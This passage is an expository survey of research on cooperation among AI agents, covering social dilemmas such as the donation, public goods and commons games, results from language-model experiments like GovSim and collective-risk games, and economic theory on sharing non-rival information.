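# Cooperation among AI agents: social dilemmas and the sharing of information that costs nothing to give

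## Background: games, payoffs and what makes a situation a social dilemma

Researchers who work on cooperation among AI agents study when programs that choose their own actions help one another. An agent may be a simulated player that has learned a simple video game, or a program built on a large language model that answers messages and uses software on somebody's behalf. Most of the research deals with social dilemmas, in which each party does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates than if all do. A newer and smaller body of work deals with help that takes nothing away from the helper, such as passing on a fact that the sender still knows afterwards. Both take their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

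### The donation game

In a game, each player chooses an action. Every combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player. In experiments, the payoffs are usually points or tokens.

In the donation game, each of two players may pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Let b be 3 and c be 1, and let the two choose at the same moment. The first player's payoffs are then:

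| | Second player helps | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | 2 | −1 |
| First player refuses | 3 | 0 |

If both players help, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a net payoff of 2. If only one helps, the helper ends with −1 and the other player with 3. If neither helps, both stay at 0.

If the second player helps, the first player gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If the second player refuses, the first player gets 0 by refusing and −1 by helping. Refusing gives one point more in either case, so it is a dominant action, meaning one that does better than the alternatives whatever the others do. The second player faces the same payoffs, so if both players look only to their own payoff, both refuse and get 0. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own action, but each would have got 2 if both had helped.

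The one-point advantage of refusing is the cost c. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, write the four payoffs as b − c, −c, b and 0, which shows that b does not affect the temptation to refuse. If b rises to 100, mutual refusal forgoes a much larger gain, but refusing still beats helping by exactly 1. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of language models, uses a three-player version and varies the benefit while holding the cost fixed, so that a change in the models' willingness to help reflects what the others stand to gain. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, instead removed the cost, so that an agent gains nothing by withholding information.

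All this holds for a single encounter. If the same two players meet repeatedly, one player's refusal to help may lead the other to refuse later, so helping can give a player a higher total payoff than refusing.

### Public goods and common resources

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a typical version. Each of four participants receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In other words, the pot grows by a factor of 1.6 and the players split it equally. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the possible results are these:

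| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Each player ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute and 20 if none do. But a contributor who switches to keeping the tokens always gains 12, going from 32 to 44 when the other three contribute and from 8 to 20 when nobody else does. Benefiting from others' contributions without contributing is called free-riding, and here it is the dominant action.

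Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the general payoff rule. With n players and a multiplier m, a player who starts with e tokens and contributes x of them ends with e − x + mX/n, where X is the whole group's contribution. The game is a dilemma when m lies between 1 and n, because each contributed token then makes the group richer but returns less than one token to the contributor. The difference between the group's return and the contributor's can be very large. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), the multiplier is 5 and each contributed token returns half a token to the contributor, so a player gives up half a token to produce five for the group.

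When the multiplier m equals the number of players n, a player who contributes a token gets the whole token back and loses nothing. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) describes a game with four players and a multiplier of 4 as a high-stakes condition, but players in that game also lose nothing by contributing. When the language-model agents could not exchange messages, they contributed at a rate of 55%, only slightly more than the 48% at a multiplier of 1.6. Players could also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, so the game is not a clean test of whether agents help when they lose nothing by it.

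With a shared resource, the temptation is to take too much, rather than to contribute too little as with a public good. Suppose four fishers share a lake, and each extra fish caught today leaves the lake two fish poorer next season, a loss that falls equally on all four. Whoever catches the fish gains one and loses half of one, while the other three lose half each. The group loses one fish overall, yet each fisher has reason to keep fishing until the stock collapses. This is the tragedy of the commons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small software example, in which an automated assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Information differs from these resources because sharing a fact doesn't use it up.

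### Four games told apart by the order of their payoffs

Researchers use four letters for the payoffs of any two-player game in which each side either cooperates or defects (declines to cooperate). R is the reward each gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the "sucker's" payoff S. In the donation game above, T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1.

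The order of these four numbers decides what sort of problem the players have. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, build four standard games by assigning the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders:

| Game | Order | T | R | P | S | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Defect, whatever the other does |
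| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Do the opposite of the other |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Do the same as the other |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Cooperate, whatever the other does |

The donation game has the order T > R > P > S, so it is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the game's payoffs in terms of the benefit b of getting home and the cost c of clearing the road. With b = 3 and c = 1 again, the drivers get 2.5 each if they share the shovelling and 0 each if neither shovels. If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 3. Each driver would rather the other did the work, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck.

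In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Neither has a reason to switch to hares if the other is sure to hunt the stag. But the other might not, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Harmony doesn't have this risk because cooperating is the dominant action, meaning it is a player's best choice whatever the other does.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a formal test for a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P), than being exploited (R > S), and than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). There must also be a reason to defect. This can be "greed", when exploiting a cooperator gives more than mutual cooperation (T > R), "fear", when mutual defection gives more than being exploited (P > S), or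 both. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs and, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* points out, imply nothing about anyone's feelings. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, Snowdrift has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. Harmony has neither, so it is not a social dilemma.

The term "social dilemma" is also used more loosely. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, counts some Harmony games as "relaxed" social dilemmas, and defines Harmony more broadly, requiring only R > T and S > P. Even the shovelling example narrowly fails the strict test, because T + S and 2R both equal 5, since the same amount of snow has to be cleared whoever does it. The last condition is the one that matters for free help, because greed and fear both equal c in the donation game, so both are zero when c is zero.

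### Agents that learn and agents that follow instructions

Experiments on these problems use two quite different kinds of artificial agent. The older kind learns by reinforcement, that is, by trial and reward. It begins by acting at random, receives a number after each action, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely. In the method that Leibo and colleagues used, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each step the agent moves its estimate towards

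r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward r it has just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the new situation s′. The factor γ, 0.99 by default, makes later rewards count for slightly less. Nobody tells such an agent to cooperate or to compete. It learns from its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of the scenery.

Leibo and colleagues studied social dilemmas in which cooperation is a way of behaving over time rather than a single choice between two options. They called these sequential social dilemmas. In Gathering, one of their two simulated worlds, two agents collect apples worth one point each. Either can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the victim from play for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents from worlds with few apples fired much more often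 than agents from worlds with plenty. The researchers then matched peaceful and aggressive agents in every pairing and averaged the rewards to get values for T, R, P and S. Most of the settings that passed the test for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

In their second world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. The researchers found that larger neural networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack but more aggressive in Gathering. Their explanation is that larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill, which is hunting together in Wolfpack and aiming the beam in Gathering.

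This work was unusual for its time. The famous successes of game-playing AI had come in chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is no reason to cooperate. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that the field focused too much on such games. Using keywords as a rough guide, they estimated that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on purely opposed interests, compared with about 2% in economics. They proposed a field called cooperative AI, which would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare and would shift attention from zero-sum games to social dilemmas. The idea had interdisciplinary roots, and they credit Sarit Kraus with urging the study of mixed motives as early as 1997. Sequential social dilemmas remain a standard test bed,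 and in *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a suite of them to run faster.

The newer kind of agent is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as sending messages or using tools, over many steps. The experimenter describes the game in words, and the model replies with a move. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, for instance, the model receives an explanation of the shared pot and must reply with a whole number from 0 to 20 and a reason of at most twelve words. In later rounds, the text given to the model typically also includes a record of earlier moves and payoffs.

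Payoffs work differently for different kinds of agent. When an agent is trained in the game, the reward shapes its behaviour. For a language-model agent, the payoff is usually a number in a text, and the model pursues it only as far as its instructions and earlier training lead it to. The wording of the instructions therefore matters a good deal, and it varies between experiments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any suggestion of what the agents should aim for, while Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole group.

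It also means that a language-model agent will not necessarily choose a dominant action. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small models play ten rounds of Harmony without exchanging messages. In Harmony, cooperating is the better move in every round, whatever the partner does. In 591 of 600 pairs running Qwen 2.5 7B, both agents kept alternating between cooperating and defecting.

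## What agents do when cooperation costs them something

In most experiments on language-model agents, an agent gains points by defecting, at least in the short run, whereas in Harmony it loses them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to test whole groups of such agents when they had this incentive to defect. It introduced GovSim, a simulated commons in which the agents have to share a resource without destroying it.

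### Emptying the lake

In GovSim's main scenario, five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then reveals all the catches and the agents talk freely. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts 12 months. The group can take 50 tons a month (10 tons per agent) from a full lake indefinitely, because the other 50 tons grow back to 100. Two further scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

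The temptation to defect is weaker here than in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent gains in any one month by taking somewhat more than its share. But all five end with 120 tons apiece if each takes 10 tons a month, compared with 20 if they empty the lake at once. As Piatti and colleagues point out, even a purely selfish agent has to limit its catch if it wants a high total over the year.

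Most of the models took too much of the shared resource for it to last. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario. Groups of GPT-4o agents sustained the resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7%), GPT-4 Turbo (40%), Qwen-110B (20%) and GPT-4 (6.7%). The other models failed every time, usually within the first month or two. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. Researchers still use the test bed; for example, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds self-government to it.

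Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The warning applied what philosophers call "universalization", which means asking what would happen if everybody acted as you are about to act. Groups given the warning survived four months longer on average, and their total gain rose by 29 units.

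The sentence seems to have prompted moral reasoning, but it also gave the agents the largest sustainable catch (the "certain amount"), so they no longer had to work it out. Other results suggest that working it out was the hard part. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models separately how much to harvest, with no group to talk to, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long their groups survived. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that agents may fail because they cannot predict the long-term effects of their actions.

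Communication also reduced overuse. Among the four models whose agents had sustained the resource in more than 10% of runs, agents overused it by 22% more when they could not communicate. In most of their conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. Bad arithmetic and poor coordination may therefore be enough to explain, without greed, why the fish stocks in many of GovSim's lakes collapsed.

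### Do models that reason more contribute less?

In June 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that the models that free-rode most in their public goods game were reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps in writing before they answer.

Seven copies of a model played a 15-round game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's shared pot. The game multiplied each pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members, so with all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

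Members of one group could then spend a second allowance of 20 tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three away. Members of the other group kept the second allowance. Without punishment, each agent ended a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. Punishing is itself a dilemma, because only the punisher pays for better behaviour that benefits everyone. The agents could not talk, and the program shuffled their identities every round so that none could build a relationship with a particular partner.

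The table counts a choice as free-riding when the agent contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Mean contribution | Free-riding choices | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.71 | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.88 | 0% | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.34 | 0% | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.71 | 0% | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high setting | Yes | 12.57 | 29.5% | 36.95 |
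| o3-mini, medium | Yes | 11.07 | 0% | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low | Yes | 9.28 | 7.2% | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.24 | 51.4% | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.39 | 69.3% | 39.83 |

In the experiment that this one was based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse.

The o1-mini agents gave plain reasons for their choices, such as "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the multiplier on the shared pot to 2.5 in a single extra run, o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.43. In another run, the researchers presented the game as a story about a community project, and the share of free-riding choices fell from 69% to 46%.

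This evidence does not establish that reasoning makes models selfish. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and no two models in the experiment differed only in whether they reasoned. o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini had only one run each. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is o3-mini at its three settings, where the average contribution rises with the amount of reasoning, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57.

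In the high setting, though, agents ended up with less than if nobody had contributed. Contributions of 12.57 should have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens a round, but the agents averaged 36.95. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must have destroyed the difference.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides a better test because it compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same developer. In a one-round public goods game with four players, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its "Thinking" version in 2. DeepSeek's V3 contributed in 23, and its reasoning model R1 in none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest to a single model with reasoning switched on and off, and its behavior hardly changed: it contributed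 in 99 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the decision in steps that it wrote itself. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. But in the example they give, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model that sets itself that task will contribute less, so the result doesn't show what it would do after reasoning towards some other goal.

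They then had GPT-4o and o1 agents play together for ten rounds. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more, partly by free-riding on the others' contributions, and the GPT-4o agents responded by contributing less. Groups of only o1 agents earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o agents, so the o1 agents' advantage depended on playing with agents that contributed more.

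The link between reasoning and refusing to cooperate looks even weaker in later models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate was 28.5% without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, and the rates for the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were less than a percentage point apart. Cooperation fell from one generation of OpenAI's small models to the next, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models.

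The models at the top and bottom of Affonso's ranking are not strictly comparable, because the largest models faced only scripted opponents while the smaller ones also played each other. A fairer comparison is how often each model cooperated just after its partner had cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%, so the difference in opponents does not explain most of the gap.

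de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, ran a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Three recent reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, no less than the older models in the same study. That average conceals a strong dependence on the partner. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous script and 18% with an exploitative one. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 were certainly poor contributors, but reasoning does not have that effect in general.

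### Hundreds of agents and the spread of selfish instructions

A group of five or seven is small compared with the number of AI assistants that might one day use the same online service. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of up to 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Asking a model for every move would have been expensive at that scale, so they had the model describe whole strategies in ordinary language and then turn each one into a short program that played the game by itself.

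Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini produced 9,216 strategies, written as programs, for three games: a public goods game, a game in which at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that regrows. For each game, each model wrote 512 "Collective" strategies, requested with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and 512 "Selfish" ones. Each game lasted 20 rounds. The programs could see how many players had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so reputation could not support cooperation.

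The models produced quite different strategies from the same instruction. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated enough to keep the group's earnings fairly high even when every player was Selfish. A group made up mostly of GPT's Selfish strategies earned almost as little as the game allows. Collective strategies could also do poorly. In groups of 64 sharing a resource, Gemini's Collective strategies achieved only half the possible welfare, even with no Selfish player present.

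Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and one of the two attitudes. The users' programs play in groups, and each user compares results with another user picked at random. The better the other one has done, the more likely the user is to copy that choice of model and attitude. Occasionally a choice changes at random. After 2,000 rounds of playing and copying, the populations looked like this, with welfare measured on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%):

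| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance variation in who meets whom. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of Collective users, who earn a lot together, and others copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of Collective users.

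In the public goods game, however, contributing also cost more in larger groups. The multiplier stayed at 2, so a player who contributed one token got back half a token in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a token in a group of 64. The net cost of contributing a token nearly doubled, from 0.5 to 0.97 tokens, which may explain at least part of the collapse.

The study also provides little evidence about whether models are selfish by default, because the prompts instructed them to be selfish. It shows which instructions spread when users copy whoever earns the most.

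### The same contribution at every level of risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that contribute weigh the benefit to the group against the cost. The experiment varied the stakes in the collective-risk game, which other researchers had introduced to study how groups make decisions about limiting climate change.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep the units they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

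Whether the target is worth reaching depends on p. If everyone gives 20, each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). The two are equal when p is one half, so the group earns more on average by giving exactly 120 in total when p is higher, and by giving nothing when p is lower.

Contributing is sometimes more profitable than refusing in this game. Suppose p is 0.9 and the other five players will each give 20. A sixth player who also gives 20 keeps 20 for certain, while one who gives nothing would keep only 4 on average. But if nobody else gives anything, one player's 40 units cannot reach the target, so contributing is a waste.

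Huynh and colleagues first filled all six seats with copies of one model and ran ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, gave far more. In the earlier experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk level was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1.

Four of the five models contributed to the pool even when p was zero and there was no disaster to prevent. Units in the pool then vanish and benefit no one, so neither caution nor concern for the others can explain these contributions. Caution could explain them only when there is some risk, since a very cautious player might give up 20 units to remove even a small chance of losing everything.

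The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording made little difference. Huynh and colleagues then added a sentence telling the agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average number of units each player contributed over the whole game.

| Model | Original prompt, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.1 | Own payoff stated, p = 0.9 |
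|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Once the goal was stated, most models stopped contributing when it gained them nothing, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its full share at high risk. Ignorance of the odds does not seem to explain why so few models adjusted. When asked separately whether contributing or keeping earned more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they did not change their contributions.

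Much of this behavior doesn't show up in success rates. Gemini and Grok groups both reached the target in every game, but Gemini players ended with 20 units on average and Grok players with 5, because Grok players kept contributing to a pool that was already full. Players in Qwen groups typically gave 2 units each for nine rounds, bringing the group total to 108, but most then gave nothing in the last round, and the groups reached the target in 2% of games.

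The agents did respond to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues placed a single model among five scripted partners, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models gave, and risk explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player who always made the most profitable choice. When its partners always gave the maximum, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 4.5 units over the whole game, close to the ideal of zero. Qwen gave more when its partners gave nothing, although the target was then out of reach. Qwen and Grok also kept contributing after the result was certain. Faulty addition may explain some of that, because the prompt listed past contributions without the total. The models played perfectly in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the perfect play happened to be the equal share.

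Most of these agents therefore respond to risk out of fixed habit, but their treatment of partners is less fixed. Their habits can also conflict when different models play together. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents paid exactly their shares, which left no surplus to cover the last payment that Qwen failed to make.

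Huynh and colleagues also simulated users copying the most successful model. When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, which gave the least, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30 that formed new groups of six at random, copying favoured Gemini, which gave exactly its fair share, when the risk was at least one half. Imitation can therefore favour fair contributions, although it mostly led to free-riding in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated.

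### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

In the public goods games, an agent that keeps its tokens gets a higher payoff in that round, before any punishment, whatever the others do. In GovSim, an agent gains in the short run by taking extra fish. In the collective-risk game, refusing to cooperate benefits the agent in many situations, though not in all. So when an agent refuses, there is usually a private gain that might explain it. The agent may be putting its own interest above the group's, it may have misunderstood the game, or it may be sensibly pursuing points, the only goal the prompt seems to offer.

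Models do sometimes misunderstand the game. As a check, De Melo and colleagues gave their models a Harmony game, in which a player always scores more by cooperating. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time. After a round in which both sides had defected, GPT-4o wrote that it was "likely safer" to defect again, which was false. If a model defects that often when defecting lowers its own score, its defections in a Prisoner's Dilemma cannot all be attributed to self-interest.

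The newer reasoning models cooperated in every Harmony game, so a simple mistake is a less likely explanation when one of them defects in a real dilemma. De Melo and colleagues caution that these models differ from the older ones in training and size as well as reasoning, so the improvement may have several causes.

The timing of some refusals to cooperate also makes confusion an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the last round, when they could no longer retaliate. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round of ten and never in the tenth.

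The agents' behavior could still reflect either selfishness or an attempt to play the game as intended. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, but the prompts showed each agent its running total and its rank. An agent that concludes from this that it should collect tokens has made a reasonable guess about what the experimenter wants. The collective-risk game shows how much such guesses matter, because one sentence about the goal cut Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk from about 20 units to almost nothing.

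To tell these explanations apart, an experiment must state the goal, remove the private gain from refusing, and ensure that helping still benefits someone. The zero-risk game doesn't meet the last condition, because contributions in it help no one. Yadav and colleagues met all three conditions with a task in which agents lose nothing by sharing information.

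## Goods that can be shared without being used up

A player who shares a fact still has it afterward, unlike a player who contributes a token. Economists developed terms for this difference in the mid-twentieth century, while arguing about which goods and services governments should pay for.

### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rivalrous if one party's use of it leaves less for others. Bread is rivalrous and a radio broadcast is not. In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson defined a collective good as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". The difference is easy to write in symbols. Let X be the total amount of a good and Xᵢ the amount that person i consumes. For bread,

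X = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ,

so ten loaves shared equally among five people come to two each. For a broadcast,

X = Xᵢ for every person i,

so ten hours of broadcasting are ten hours for each of the five.

A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The economist Richard Musgrave was mainly concerned with excludability. In a 1939 footnote, he described what economists later called free-riding, in which people cut their contributions to a public service that they will enjoy anyway.

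For a long time economists tended not to distinguish non-rivalry from non-excludability. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, credits Musgrave with first defining public goods by both properties, in a 1969 paper. Musgrave wrote in that paper that the two features "need not coincide". An uncrowded bridge is non-rivalrous, since one more car takes nothing from the others, but a toll gate can keep cars off it. The nectar in an orchard is rivalrous, but the owner can't keep the neighbours' bees away from it.

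Richard and Peggy Musgrave put the four combinations into a table in their 1973 textbook, and many later textbooks print a version of it. This one uses examples from the work of software agents:

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous | Private good: an hour of computing time on a rented processor | Common resource: the lock on a shared file, which any agent may take but only one can hold while it edits |
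| Non-rivalrous | Club good: a dataset that subscribers pay to download | Public good: a bug fix posted where every agent can read it |

Few real goods fit their category perfectly. Under the strict definition of a public good, an additional user must take nothing away from the others. James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, considered this requirement highly restrictive. Even the posted bug fix becomes slightly rivalrous if so many agents request the page at once that the server slows down.

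Excludability also depends on how access to a good is managed. The owner of the shared folder could limit who may lock the file, and a subscriber could post a copy of the dataset for everyone. A fact that only one agent knows is fully excludable until the agent tells someone. It is much less excludable afterwards, so a single message can move it from the left column of the table to the right.

Samuelson and Musgrave disagreed for years about whether non-rivalry or non-excludability mattered more. Samuelson argued that if a toll collector turned drivers away from an uncrowded road, each of them would lose a trip and nobody else would gain. Keeping people from a non-rivalrous good is therefore wasteful even when it is possible. Musgrave had accepted this view by 1971. An agent that keeps a useful fact to itself causes the same kind of waste and, unlike the toll collector, receives no money.

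### Arrow on information as a commodity

Kenneth Arrow applied this reasoning to knowledge in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He observed that transmitting information often costs very little. If it cost nothing, the best arrangement for society would be to give the information to everyone for free. But whoever holds the information has a small monopoly and will try to profit from it.

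Information is hard to sell because the first buyer can copy it and undercut the seller. Buyers also can't tell what it is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Patents and similar laws help only partly, because using information productively tends to reveal some of it and employees take what they know to other firms.

Free distribution makes the best use of existing information, but it gives nobody a reason to pay for research, so Arrow did not conclude that making all information free would solve the problem. Charging for information does pay for research, but the more successfully sellers charge, the fewer people use the result. Information is hard to sell because it easily reaches people who haven't paid for it, but this is an advantage when the aim is to spread what people already know.

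Some information even gains value as more people use it. Economists sometimes call such goods anti-rival, and the usual example is a language. Among software agents, a common format for reporting errors would be useless to the only agent that had adopted it, and each new user would make it more useful to the rest. In the donation game, an anti-rival good would make the cost c negative. With b = 3 and c = −1, a player who helps gets 4 if the other helps too and 1 if not, while a player who refuses gets 3 or 0. Helping is then the dominant action, and the game is a form of Harmony.

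### When sharing really is free

It is tempting to reason that information is non-rivalrous, so sharing it costs nothing, so agents that share information face no dilemma. The mistake is in the first "so". Non-rivalry guarantees that the holder still has the fact after passing it on. It does not guarantee that the fact is still worth as much to the holder. For sharing to be free of any dilemma, several other things must be true:

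- The information already exists, so nobody has to be persuaded to produce it.
- Sending it costs nothing.
- The receivers can take it in.
- The holder gains nothing from being the only one to know.
- Whatever the information points to is not scarce.

These conditions affect different parts of the payoffs. For a fact that an agent already holds, the cost of helping can be written as

c = s + a + d,

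where s is the cost of sending the fact, a is the advantage of being the only one to know it, and d is what the holder loses when others use the thing it points to. If all three are zero, passing on the fact is payoff-neutral help, meaning help that leaves the helper's own payoff exactly as it was. The effort of discovering the fact is not part of c, because the agent has spent it already. The trouble of reading the message isn't part of c either, since it reduces the benefit b to the receiver.

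A posted bug fix can meet all five conditions, but it fails one if the fix has yet to be found. Say ten agents are stuck on the same bug, finding the fix takes effort worth 3 points, and the fix is worth 2 points to each agent. An agent that finds and posts it ends up with −1, while the group gains 20 − 3 = 17. Each agent does better by waiting for another to do the work, so this is an ordinary public goods problem. If the fix were worth 5 points to each agent, they would be like the drivers in Snowdrift, each willing to do the work alone but hoping that another will.

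Once an agent has found the fix, it has spent the 3 points whether or not it posts the fix, and posting uses no more points. An experiment that gives every agent its facts at the start therefore tests willingness to share separately from willingness to investigate. Outside such an experiment, the two are harder to separate, because an agent may investigate less if it expects others to use its discoveries without giving anything in return.

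### The costs of sending and reading

Messages between programs cost very little money, but they can use up other resources. For example, if an agent can take only a limited number of actions per round and a message counts as one, each message leaves it with one fewer action for anything else.

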